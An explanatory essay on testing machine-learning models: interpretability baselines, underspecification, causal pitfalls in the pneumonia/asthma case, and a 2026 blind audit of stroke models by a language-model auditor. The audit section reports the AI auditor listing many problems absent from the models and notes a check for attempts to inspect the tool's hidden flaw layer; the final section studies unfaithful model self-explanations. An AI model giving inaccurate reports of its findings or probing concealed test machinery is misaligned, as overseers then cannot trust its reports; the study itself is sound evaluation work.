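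The method works best where researchers already understand how the model solves the task. They know little about how it answers exam questions, which share only their multiple-choice format, and the swaps had little or no advantage on those questions. The method also takes many runs of the model for each new input. A high share of successful swaps did not guarantee good predictions. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the output but did not predict well whether it was correct, probably because the model computes them properly even when it makes a mistake later.

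### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many statistical comparisons without correcting for the number that some were bound to succeed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the internals of neural networks has similar problems. It distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

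- **Estimation error:** the explanation would change with a different sample of data or a different random starting point.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the kind considered fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, a probe shows that information is present, and the researchers report that the network computes it.

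More data and standard statistics help with the first, and the paper suggests a simple test for much of the last. Researchers should run the same analysis on copies of the network with random parameters. If B is the number of random copies and k is the number that do at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

If none of 100 random copies matches the trained network, p is just under 0.01. With only 20 copies, p would still be below 0.05.

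The paper applies this test to BERT, an early language model. At every layer, a linear probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But probes on 100 random copies of BERT did so well that none of the trained network's layers was significantly better. This is probably because reviews contain words such as "terrible", and information about which words are present survives random calculations. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

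A third test measured how well a probe could predict a place's location from its name using Pythia-160m, another small language model. The numbers the network first assigns to words already gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, whereas the trained layers increased it slightly. By the last layers, the probe predicted locations clearly better from the trained network than from the random ones. Training therefore added geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

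The nonlinear Othello probes pass this kind of test easily, since they did far better on the trained network than on a random one. Swaps can have the same problem, though. The paper cites a 2025 proof that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks too. A flexible enough search for matching combinations of activations can create a match that wasn't already in the network.

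### Redundant pathways and rival explanations

Researchers often test whether a part of a network matters by removing it, which is called ablation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny network to show how this can go wrong. The input X is 0 or 1, two activations A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Setting just one of them to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who removed one part at a time would conclude that neither matters.

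Another researcher might look for the smallest part of the network that reproduces its behaviour. A and B each do this perfectly on their own. The two explanations are incompatible but equally simple, so preferring the simpler one does not help. Reporting only one would be misleading.

We can distinguish these explanations by setting A or B to 1 while X is 0. Setting A to 1 makes the output 1, which the explanation based on B alone does not predict. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation based on A alone, so only the explanation that includes both remains. In a network this small, we can see which interventions to try, but in a large one the redundant pathways may operate only in some situations, and nobody knows in advance how to separate them. The Othello network's late-game shortcuts may be an example.

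Interventions can also put a network into a state that no input produces. Suppose the adding network has an activation u that holds the sum of the first two numbers but does not affect the output, because the network uses another copy. The network also adds 2d to its answer, where d is an activation that is zero for every real input. A search for the right combination might choose the one in which u and d rise by equal amounts. Swapping that combination from the run on 4, 5 and 6 into the run on 1, 2 and 3 raises both activations by 3, so the output goes from 6 to 6 + 2 × 3 = 12.

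Every other swap of this combination would also match the prediction, so the share would be 100%, even though neither activation affects the output on any real input. The swap creates a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs. This is the internal equivalent of giving a model conflicting readings from two thermometers, and the remedy is similar. Checking d on real inputs would show that it is always zero, so the swap moved it outside its normal range. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2023 research that found such illusions in language models.

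Less extreme edits can also cause problems. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, edited the activations of a chess-playing network and found that the edits had to weaken exponentially as the game record got longer, or the network's output might be invalid. When an edited network gives a strange answer, the cause may be the size of the edit rather than a fault in what the network has learned.

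### What internal access adds to input queries

Some questions about a network cannot be answered from its inputs and outputs. For example, a network that adds three numbers by starting with the first two always gives the same output as one that starts with the last two. Distinguishing them requires changing something inside the network.

The order of addition doesn't matter to someone who just wants the total, unless the network has a fault. Suppose its internal sum cannot go above 20. If the network adds the first two numbers first, it will get 15, 10 and 1 wrong but 1, 10 and 8 right. A tester who knows the order can choose inputs that expose the fault, while one who relies on random small numbers may never find it. An ordinary input query then shows the fault, which is more convincing than the internal evidence because it involves nothing artificial.

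Internal access is also useful when nobody knows the right answer. The swaps in the names task gave warning of wrong answers without anyone supplying the correct ones, on prompts where the model's own probabilities were a poor guide. That result also avoids the worst of the dead-salmon problem, because Huang and colleagues tested their internal accounts on something they had not fitted them to predict.

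But a sound internal representation does not guarantee sound output. The Othello network's internal board is among the best-tested representations in any network, and the network's most probable move is almost always legal. Cao and colleagues found, however, that the total probability the network assigns to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58.

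## Deciding what a wrong answer says about the model

A model's answer can differ from the expected one because the model is faulty, but also because the question was unfair or the expected answer was wrong. A tester can look for the cause by working through four questions:

1. Do the training data cover the situation that the what-if question describes?
2. Do other models with the same held-out score give the same answer?
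3. Does the what-if question concern the effect of a change, when the model contains only associations?
4. Is the expected answer wrong?

These questions are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Checking coverage requires only the training data, comparing models requires more fitting, and the last two questions require knowledge of the subject. A wrong answer can have several causes, so it is worth finishing the list even after finding one of them.

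Many of the examples below come from the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of these patients died in hospital. In the 1990s, researchers fitted models to the records to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could treat at home.

### Whether the data cover the question

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the pneumonia records with a model that adds up a score for each of 46 facts about a patient and for each of ten pairs of facts. The total is the predicted log-odds of death. Each score depends on only one or two facts, so doctors can plot them all and see how every value affects the prediction.

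Suppose a tester changes a patient's heart rate from 130 to 80 and expects the predicted risk to fall to that of someone with a normal pulse. The model's prediction would mean very little, because 80 is outside the data support: no patient in the records has a heart rate between 40 and 120. The database uses 0 both for normal values and for values missing from the medical notes, and 91% of patients have a 0 for heart rate. The tester therefore has to enter 0 to test a normal pulse.

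The held-out score cannot reveal this gap, because the held-out records use the same coding, but a histogram of the recorded heart rates shows it. Whether the gap matters depends on how the hospital will supply heart rates to the model. If clerks go on entering 0 for a normal pulse, the model will never receive a value of 80. If the hospital connects the model to bedside monitors, most of the heart rates it receives will be values missing from its data.

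### Whether equally accurate models agree

Data can also thin out gradually. Most of the pneumonia patients were between 60 and 90, and very few were 95 or older. In Caruana and colleagues' model, the risk score for age falls above 100, where a tester would expect it to rise or at least level off. The researchers suspect that the fall is not real, because when they fitted the model to 100 random resamples of the training records, the fits varied so much above the age of 90 that the risk could just as well be constant there.

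The model also has a small jump in risk at about age 67. The fits agreed fairly well on this jump, so it may reflect something real, such as changes in activity or health insurance after retirement.

Resampling shows how much an answer depends on which cases happened to be in the data. Refitting on the same data from different random starting points shows how much it depends on the starting point. If equally accurate fits give different answers, the data and the score were not enough to decide between them.

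D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. While almost everyone is still susceptible, each infected person infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average. The number of infected people then grows in proportion to

exp((β − 1/D) × t)

Case counts from the early weeks can therefore determine β − 1/D, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give growth of about 10% a day. If isolating patients cut the infectious period to four days, the epidemic would keep growing by about 5% a day with the first pair of values, but shrink by about 10% a day with the second. Without intervention, about 6% of the population would be infected at the peak with the first pair and 30% with the second.

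D'Amour and colleagues found similar disagreements in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged about 76% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. All the copies shared most of this drop, so picking the best one would recover only a little of it.

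The study also found that equally accurate networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data. Models that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records changed some of their predictions when the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and altered the laboratory tests. The number of changed predictions depended partly on the random seed.

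D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, in which equally accurate models disagree, from structural failure, in which the data favour the wrong answer and every accurate model gives it. A builder can address underspecification by choosing a model that gives the expected answer, without losing any held-out accuracy. To fix structural failure, the builder needs different data or a different kind of model, and the held-out score may fall.

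These networks are now old, but newer ones also differ. Teoh and colleagues' 2025 taxi networks, for example, were equally good at choosing legal turns but not equally good at handling detours. However, those networks were trained on different tasks, so the differences were not just due to chance.

In a much earlier example, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the pneumonia records. Each model listed the patients it predicted were most likely to survive, and its error rate was the share of those patients who died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other, whether the lists covered 10% of patients or 60%.

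The researchers then checked whether five of the models made the same mistakes. When each model's list contained about 30% of the 4,352 test patients, 31 of the patients on at least one list died. Only one of the 31 was on all five lists, and 12 were on just one. The choice of model would therefore have affected which patients went home, and the error rates gave little reason to prefer one model to another.

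A few refits are not enough to show that models agree. If ten refits all give the same answer, up to 26% of possible refits could still give a different one, by the 95% bound used earlier for violation rates.

A tester can also refit the model without particular training cases. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs. For each test image, they fitted a simple formula that predicts a classifier's output from which training photographs it had seen. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training photographs, or 0.4% of the set, could make the prediction wrong. The researchers chose the photographs that mattered most to each prediction, and removing 200 at random would do much less damage. If a disputed answer depends on so few cases, those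 cases are worth checking for errors.

Agreement between models does not prove that their answer is right. Straight lines fitted to y = x² between 0 and 1 all give the same wrong answer at x = 3. Fitting a different kind of model with the same held-out score is a useful further check.

### Whether the question is about causes

Suppose an outcome is exactly y = 2x + 3t, but nobody recorded t, which averages 0.5x. A model fitted to x and y alone has a slope of 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5, because the slope includes the effect of t. If x has a standard deviation of 1 and t varies around 0.5x with a standard deviation of 0.2, the model's R² on held-out data is 0.97, and refitting it would give the same slope.

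If someone raises x by 1 and t stays the same, y rises by only 2. For example, x might be the hours of tutoring a pupil receives and t the amount of help from parents. Parents who pay for more tutoring may also help more, but buying an extra hour doesn't make them help more. If an experimenter assigned the hours at random, x and t would no longer be related, and the model's R² would fall to 0.26.

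The slope of 3.5 would be the right answer if x caused t. For example, if t is homework and tutors set half an hour of it for each hour of tutoring, an extra hour of tutoring raises y by 2 directly and by another 1.5 through the homework. The records of x and y would look the same in both situations, so the tester needs an experiment or some knowledge of tutoring to tell which answer is right.

Recording t helps in one situation but not the other. A model fitted to both x and t is y = 2x + 3t, and its partial dependence on x has a slope of 2.

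| How x and t are related | True effect of raising x by 1 | Slope for x without t | Partial dependence on x with t recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| t affects x, or something else affects both | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| x affects t | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

*Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) credits Zhao and Hastie (2021) with a general condition under which partial dependence estimates the causal effect of an input x on the outcome y. The condition is that the other inputs satisfy Judea Pearl's back-door criterion. This requires that none of them is an effect of x and that together they block every path between x and y that begins with a cause of x.

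The condition works because the two calculations are then the same. When the back-door criterion holds, the average outcome if everyone had x = v is

average over cases i of E[y | x = v, other inputs of case i]

where E[y | …] is the true average of y for cases with those inputs. Partial dependence is the same average with the model's output f in place of the true one. The model must therefore be accurate for every combination of v with the other inputs, including combinations that may be rare or missing in the data.

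In the first row of the table, t satisfies the criterion, so partial dependence gives the correct effect. In the second row, t fails the criterion because it is an effect of x. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence shows what the paper calls a natural direct effect, which is how the model's output changes with one input while the others keep the values they would have had anyway. Partial dependence therefore leaves out any effect that passes through the other inputs. Plotting the total effect requires a causal model of how the inputs affect each other.

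The data alone cannot confirm or refute the back-door criterion, as *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) points out. Someone has to argue that no important common cause is missing. This is often difficult with medical records, because doctors' decisions affect both what the records contain and what happens to the patients.

The pneumonia model predicts a lower risk for patients without a recorded level of blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues think this is because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. Skipping the test would lower the predicted risk but would not make the patient safer.

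Cooper and colleagues had already drawn this distinction in 1997. One of their methods searched for causal diagrams that fitted the records, and several could fit equally well. They noted that such diagrams were equivalent for predicting deaths but not for predicting the effects of treatments.

### Whether the expected answer is wrong

Sometimes a surprising answer is correct. Caruana and colleagues also fitted a model to about 196,000 hospital patients to predict who would return within 30 days. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in the past year lowered it. Many patients with that many visits come in once or twice a week for dialysis, so they are already receiving regular care. A tester who had written down that more visits should mean more risk would have counted the lower prediction as a violation.

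When a result surprises physicists, either their expectation or the measurement may be wrong. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recall that in 1998, two teams set out to measure how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing down and found that it was speeding up. Physicists looked for errors from dust, calibration and biased samples before accepting that their expectation had been wrong. In 2011, the OPERA experiment seemed to detect neutrinos travelling faster than light. In that case the expectation was right and the timing equipment was faulty.

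In the best-known medical case, which concerns pneumonia patients with asthma, the model's answer and the expected answer were correct answers to different questions.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues used a program that learned simple rules from 9,847 of the pneumonia patients. One rule classified patients as low risk if they were under 23 and had enough oxygen in their blood. The researchers tested the rules on the other 4,352 patients, 451 of whom had died.

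The most accurate set of rules was right about 90% of these patients, but only because it labelled nearly everyone low-risk, including 422 of those who died. The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low-risk. A set of rules that met this standard labelled 1,521 patients (35%) low-risk, and 15 of them died. Its accuracy was only 45% because it labelled so many survivors high-risk.

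According to Caruana and colleagues, the program also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors would expect the opposite, because asthma makes breathing difficult. The pattern in the records was real, though, because hospitals usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

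This explanation is plausible, and Caruana took part in the original study, but nobody could check it with those data because the 46 facts used in the models do not include treatment. The conclusion about the model's use does not depend on every detail of the explanation, because the records contain only hospital patients and cannot show what would have happened to them at home.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose the death rates were as follows:

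| Patients | Died after the hospital care they received | Would have died at home |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5% | 25% |
| Without asthma | 11% | 15% |

A model fitted to hospital records learns the middle column and correctly gives patients with asthma the lower risk. But a doctor deciding whom to send home needs the last column. If the doctor chooses the patients with the lowest predicted risk, those with asthma will be among the first sent home. The held-out score would not reveal the danger, because the held-out patients were also in hospital.

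Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that any model fitted to these records assumes that patients who rarely die in hospital would do no worse at home. They planned to check this assumption with another set of records that included patients treated at home.

As in the tutoring example, there is an x, here asthma, and a t, here intensive care. Asthma led to intensive care, which prevented deaths, so the model's answer included the benefit of that care. Recording intensive care would help separate its effect from that of asthma, but there would still be no data on patients at home. The question about home treatment is therefore causal and also outside the data support, even though the records contain plenty of people with asthma.

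The rule learner, logistic regression and Caruana and colleagues' own model all predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, so refitting would not have exposed the problem. The failure was structural, because the pattern did help to predict deaths in the records.

### Repairing the pneumonia model

The most accurate models in the original project were neural networks. On one set of pneumonia records, a network had a 0.86 chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the records described here, the networks' advantage was only about 0.02. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. Nobody had confirmed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern, but it seemed almost certain that they had.

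The researchers knew they could correct a network for asthma by removing asthma from the inputs, leaving patients with asthma out of the training data, or recording all of those patients as having died. Each method has drawbacks. The last, for example, confuses receiving intensive care with dying. But the researchers worried more that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns they did not know about, since other patients, such as pregnant women, might also have received especially intensive treatment. They chose logistic regression, where they could find the number attached to asthma and change it.

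Caruana and colleagues' later model allowed the same repair with less loss of accuracy. It had a 0.858 chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. An expert can delete the asthma score or replace it with one that raises the risk. Each score averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the average prediction.

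Plotting the scores also showed two similar patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more intensive care, and they would remove or edit both scores if further investigation confirmed this.

Without the asthma score, the model predicts the same risk for patients with asthma as for otherwise similar patients without it, although the risk at home is probably higher for those with asthma. The records do not show how much higher, so any replacement score has to come from doctors' judgement or other data. The model's accuracy on held-out patients cannot confirm that deleting the score is right. It will probably fall slightly, because asthma did predict survival among those patients.

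Another repair is to remove asthma from the inputs and refit the model, but Caruana and colleagues warn that this can change the scores of the related inputs that remain. For example, the model might assign some of asthma's apparent benefit to wheezing, which would make the dangerous pattern harder to find.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the original model is correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they usually receive, which can be estimated from the records. This use still depends on hospitals treating patients with asthma as they did when the records were made.

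### Hidden faults and harmless ones

In the pneumonia case, people found the fault because they could read the model's rules. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn that faults no test can detect may also bias the quantity researchers care about, partly because different parameter values can produce the same observations, as different combinations of β and D do early in an epidemic.

Conversely, a test can detect a real fault that has no important effect on the quantity of interest. For example, physicists sometimes train a classifier to distinguish real data from data simulated by their model. If the classifier succeeds, the model is wrong somewhere, but the difference it detected may be tiny and have no effect on the measurement. Similarly, the model with a slope of 3.5 is wrong about the effect of raising x, but this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict y and will never change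 x.

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues divide faults into four kinds:

- **Structural faults** are missing or incorrect parts of the model itself, such as a missing cause.
- **Numerical faults** come from approximations in the calculations.
- **Distributional faults** come from wrong assumptions about randomness, such as assuming that large errors are rarer than they are.
- **Observational faults** come from how people collected the data, including the instruments they used and the cases they selected.

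The pneumonia records have at least two observational faults. They use 0 for normal values, which is easy to handle once noticed, and they omit patients treated at home, which is much harder to correct because no recoding can supply the missing outcomes. The unrecorded treatment is closer to a structural fault. According to Cruz-Martinez and colleagues, researchers can often correct numerical and observational faults or allow for them with wider margins of uncertainty, while structural and distributional faults tend to call for avoiding the affected inputs or relying more directly on data.

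A failed test rarely shows which kind of fault is responsible. Researchers can narrow it down with a closure test, in which they generate artificial data from a known process and check whether their method recovers that process. In the tutoring example, a tester could simulate pupils with a true effect of 2, hide the parents' help from the model, and see that the fitted slope is 3.5. This would show how much a hidden cause of that size could distort the slope, but not whether the real data contain such a cause.

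Running many tests creates another problem, because some will fail by chance. If a sound model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, the chance that it fails at least one is 64%. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues therefore suggest considering how many tests the researchers ran, why they ran them, and how plausible the suspected fault is.

Correcting a fault can also hide useful evidence. The asthma pattern was dangerous in a model used to decide which patients to send home, but it was evidence that intensive care was saving lives. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk by Caruana, calls this "great news for healthcare". A hospital that edits the asthma score should keep the original model if it wants to study how well its treatments work.

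### Four possible verdicts

A model is unsuitable for a use that depends on answers the model gets wrong and the available data cannot correct. The verdict should name the use, because the same model may be sound for another. For example, the unedited pneumonia model is unsuitable for choosing who can stay at home, but an insurer may have no reason to stop using it.

If the wrong answers come only from a part of the input range with little or no data, the model is unsuitable in that region. The builders can make the program refuse those inputs or pass them to a person. For the pneumonia model, those inputs could include patients over 95, or any heart rate that the hospital has not converted to the database's coding. If such inputs are common, the restricted model may handle too few cases to be useful.

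Testers can repair a model if they can find the source of the wrong answer and have independent evidence of what the answer should be. They then need to rerun all the tests, because a change that fixes one answer can spoil another. They should avoid choosing a repair because it gives the result they hoped for. Physicists often guard against this with blind analysis, hiding the final result until they have finished correcting the method. A hospital could do something similar by agreeing on changes to the model before seeing how those changes affect which patients go home.

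Otherwise, the verdict should be undecided, as when equally accurate models disagree or nobody can say whether the expected answer is correct. For example, the pneumonia model has a second jump in risk at about age 86, which could be an accident of fitting or a sign that doctors treat patients over 85 differently. Caruana and colleagues suggest fitting the model to another sample to see whether the jump persists.

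An undecided verdict is more useful when it comes with a description of the evidence that would settle the question. In the epidemic example, researchers could follow a few dozen patients to see whether they stay infectious for about five days or about twenty. The result would show whether isolation after four days is likely to stop the epidemic. More case counts from the early weeks would not help, because both pairs of values give the same predicted growth.

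## How often questioning finds real faults

About twenty years after the original pneumonia project, Caruana and colleagues found two more patterns like the asthma one, and nobody knows how many remain. To measure how well a method of questioning works, researchers need models whose faults they already know. They can add an error to a working model, then give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the error is, or whether there is one.

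Researchers have to count false alarms as well as the planted faults that the auditor finds, because an auditor who called every prediction wrong would find every planted fault. Including models without a planted fault helps researchers count false alarms, much as copies of a network with random parameters help them test explanations of the network's internal workings.

### A blind audit of stroke models

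*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports a test like this, run in November 2026 on records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Liu and Yang fitted models to patients who joined by March 1995 and tested them on the 7,686 who joined later. Each model used 25 facts recorded when a patient joined, and predicted one of two outcomes: death within six months, or death or dependency at six months.

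For each outcome, they fitted a logistic regression, a neural network, gradient-boosted trees (which add up the outputs of many small decision trees) and an explainable boosting machine. The last adds up scores for single facts and pairs of facts, like Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model. They compared the models by C statistic, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. All eight models had held-out C statistics between 0.789 and 0.794, which gave almost no reason to prefer any one of them.

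Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model by adding an error δ(x) to its log-odds f(x):

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

- In one copy, δ was −1 for patients who shared two or three characteristics, such as women who had lost half their field of vision.
- In another, δ reversed the effect of an established risk factor. In one model, for example, drowsiness had raised the log-odds by about 1.1 on average, and in the flawed copy it lowered them by the same amount.
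- In the third, δ was +1 or −1 for everyone above a certain age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke.

A shift of −1 would reduce a predicted risk of death of 21.5%, the actual death rate among the test patients, to about 9%.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could invent patients and receive the audited model's log-odds for them, but could not see that model's parameters or any real patient's record. Its task was to explain what the model computes and to list the model's problems and any relationships a doctor would not expect. The instructions described the three kinds of problem but did not mention that anyone had planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, and a program judged the reports by rules Liu and Yang had set beforehand.

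Before the first audit, Liu and Yang noticed that error messages from failed queries exposed the layer of code that added the flaw. They removed this information to keep the flaw hidden. When they later checked the queries, they found no attempts to look inside the tool.

| Planted flaw | Audits by GPT-6 Astra that found it | Models where a purpose-written script found it |
|---|---|---|
| Group with risk set too low | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
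| Reversed risk factor | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| All | 69 of 72 | 24 of 24 |

GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 96% of audits. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the result amounts to finding the flaw in 23 of 24 models, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest reversal, which concerned patients who have trouble judging where things are.

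The script had an advantage because its writers knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of ten established risk factors, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own medical knowledge. But GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the kinds of problem, so the study does not show whether it would find a kind that nobody had described.

### Checking the other reports

The audits listed 1,132 problems, or about 12 each, and Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them by querying the models again. A reported step or group passed if the model's log-odds changed by at least 0.25 on average in the reported direction. A report that a risk factor worked backwards passed if the factor's average effect was reversed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 60% did. They then sorted the failures into three classes, using criteria they chose after seeing the results.

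| Kind of report | Checkable | Passed | Real but small | True for some patients | Not found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Reversed risk factor | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Group | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports described something real but small. The predictions of boosted trees and explainable boosting machines change in steps by design, so an auditor who looks closely will always find steps. GPT-6 Astra listed about 20 problems per audit for these models, but 1.5 for the logistic regressions.

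About 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. Reports of reversed risk factors were the least reliable. More than half of the checkable ones described reversals that were not in the model, and at least 21 of the 22 that passed described the planted reversals. These reports especially need checking because doctors would probably worry about them most.

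The planted flaw was first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful audits. But a problem at the top of the list is not necessarily serious. GPT-6 Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of models without planted flaws, and the first problem listed passed the check in only six of those audits. Some of those six problems may be genuine faults, since these models could have natural flaws.

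Three-quarters of the models in this test had a planted flaw, which is probably far more than in practice. Suppose only 5 models in 100 had a flaw as large as the planted ones. At the same rates, GPT-6 Astra would list that flaw first for about 5 models, but it would also report problems in about 83 of the other 95. For about 24 of those 83, the first problem would pass the check. Liu and Yang therefore recommend having a program check each report against the model before a person reads it, which requires more queries but no more patient data.

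The planted flaws also differ from the asthma pattern, which raised the pneumonia models' held-out scores because it helped them predict deaths. The planted flaws were errors added after fitting, and the larger ones would probably have lowered the held-out score noticeably. One reversed the effect of age, which changed the predictions for 96% of patients. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can find large errors by querying a model, but weaker evidence that it can find faults that don't lower the held-out score.

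### Describing the model and learning about patients

Each audit also produced a formula that imitated the model. On the test patients, these formulas had an average R² of 0.976 with the models' log-odds, compared with 0.959 for simpler formulas that an analyst fitted. They had a median of 128 terms instead of 42, which is too many for a doctor to read quickly. Giving GPT-6 Astra the parameters of the two neural networks that had no planted flaws raised the R² only from 0.947 to 0.951.

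This R² compares the formula with the model, not with patients' outcomes. A formula can therefore describe a model accurately and repeat all its mistakes. For example, an auditor could correctly report that the pneumonia model's risk score falls above the age of 100, even though patients' actual risk probably doesn't.

Liu and Yang tested this difference directly. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships, none already established, from the eight models without planted flaws. Liu and Yang added each one to a regression on the patients who joined the trial later. They counted a relationship as holding if its effect had the predicted direction and a 95% interval that excluded zero. For comparison, they also tested relationships from a regression scan of the original data, the strongest interactions in the models, and pairs of facts chosen at random.

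| Source | Held in later patients | Held, among those that first passed the same test on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Models' strongest interactions | 35 of 348 (10%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| Random pairs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

All 17 established relationships they tested held in the later patients, so the test could detect well-known effects. The regression scan's 28% is not directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 11%, because the scan's list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. After the check on the training data, the two were about equally reliable. The scan had also found 16 of the 19 GPT-6 Astra relationships that passed both tests, counting each relationship once per outcome.

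GPT-6 Astra also estimated the probability that each relationship would hold, but its estimates only weakly predicted which ones did. A hospital could therefore use such an audit to decide whether to trust a model, but it should test the unexpected relationships on patients before treating them as medical findings.

The study covers one auditor and one dataset. The trial's data are public and many researchers have analysed them, so GPT-6 Astra may have known some of the results. That would matter more for the relationships it proposed than for the planted flaws, which it could not have learned about from any publication.

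### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

Language models can explain their own answers, but an explanation can be convincing without being true. One test is whether the explanation helps someone predict how the model will answer altered prompts. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer yes when asked whether penguins can fly. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though that answer is correct. Because the expected answer comes from the model's explanation, the tester needs to know that penguins are birds, but not whether penguins can fly.

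Chen and colleagues took the altered questions to which an explanation implied an answer and measured how often the model gave that answer. They called this the explanation's precision. On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-4, the leading model at the time, were about 80% precise, compared with about 50% for guessing. Precision was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to give explanations that people like may not make the explanations more accurate.

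They also checked the measure with a kind of planted fault, forcing a model to justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect badly wrong explanations, though subtler faults may be harder to detect.

High precision does not prove that an explanation is useful, because a reader might have predicted the answers without it. More recent studies therefore compare predictions with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

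normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, raising accuracy from 80% to 85% is a normalised gain of 25%, because the explanation removed a quarter of the errors.

### Finding out what changes an answer

Many studies of language models plant a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and test whether the model admits to following it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

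1. A language model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt.
3. It edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to test possible causes, collects 30 new answers to each version, and records how often the behaviour occurs.
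4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and weakly supported explanations are dropped.

One investigation looked at how Gemma-3-27B, a Google model from 2025, explained a piece of code called randomNum(max, min). The code multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds the result down and adds "min". With a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, the results run from 2 to 11. Gemma usually described the steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9.

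| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment on how the code uses the two numbers | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

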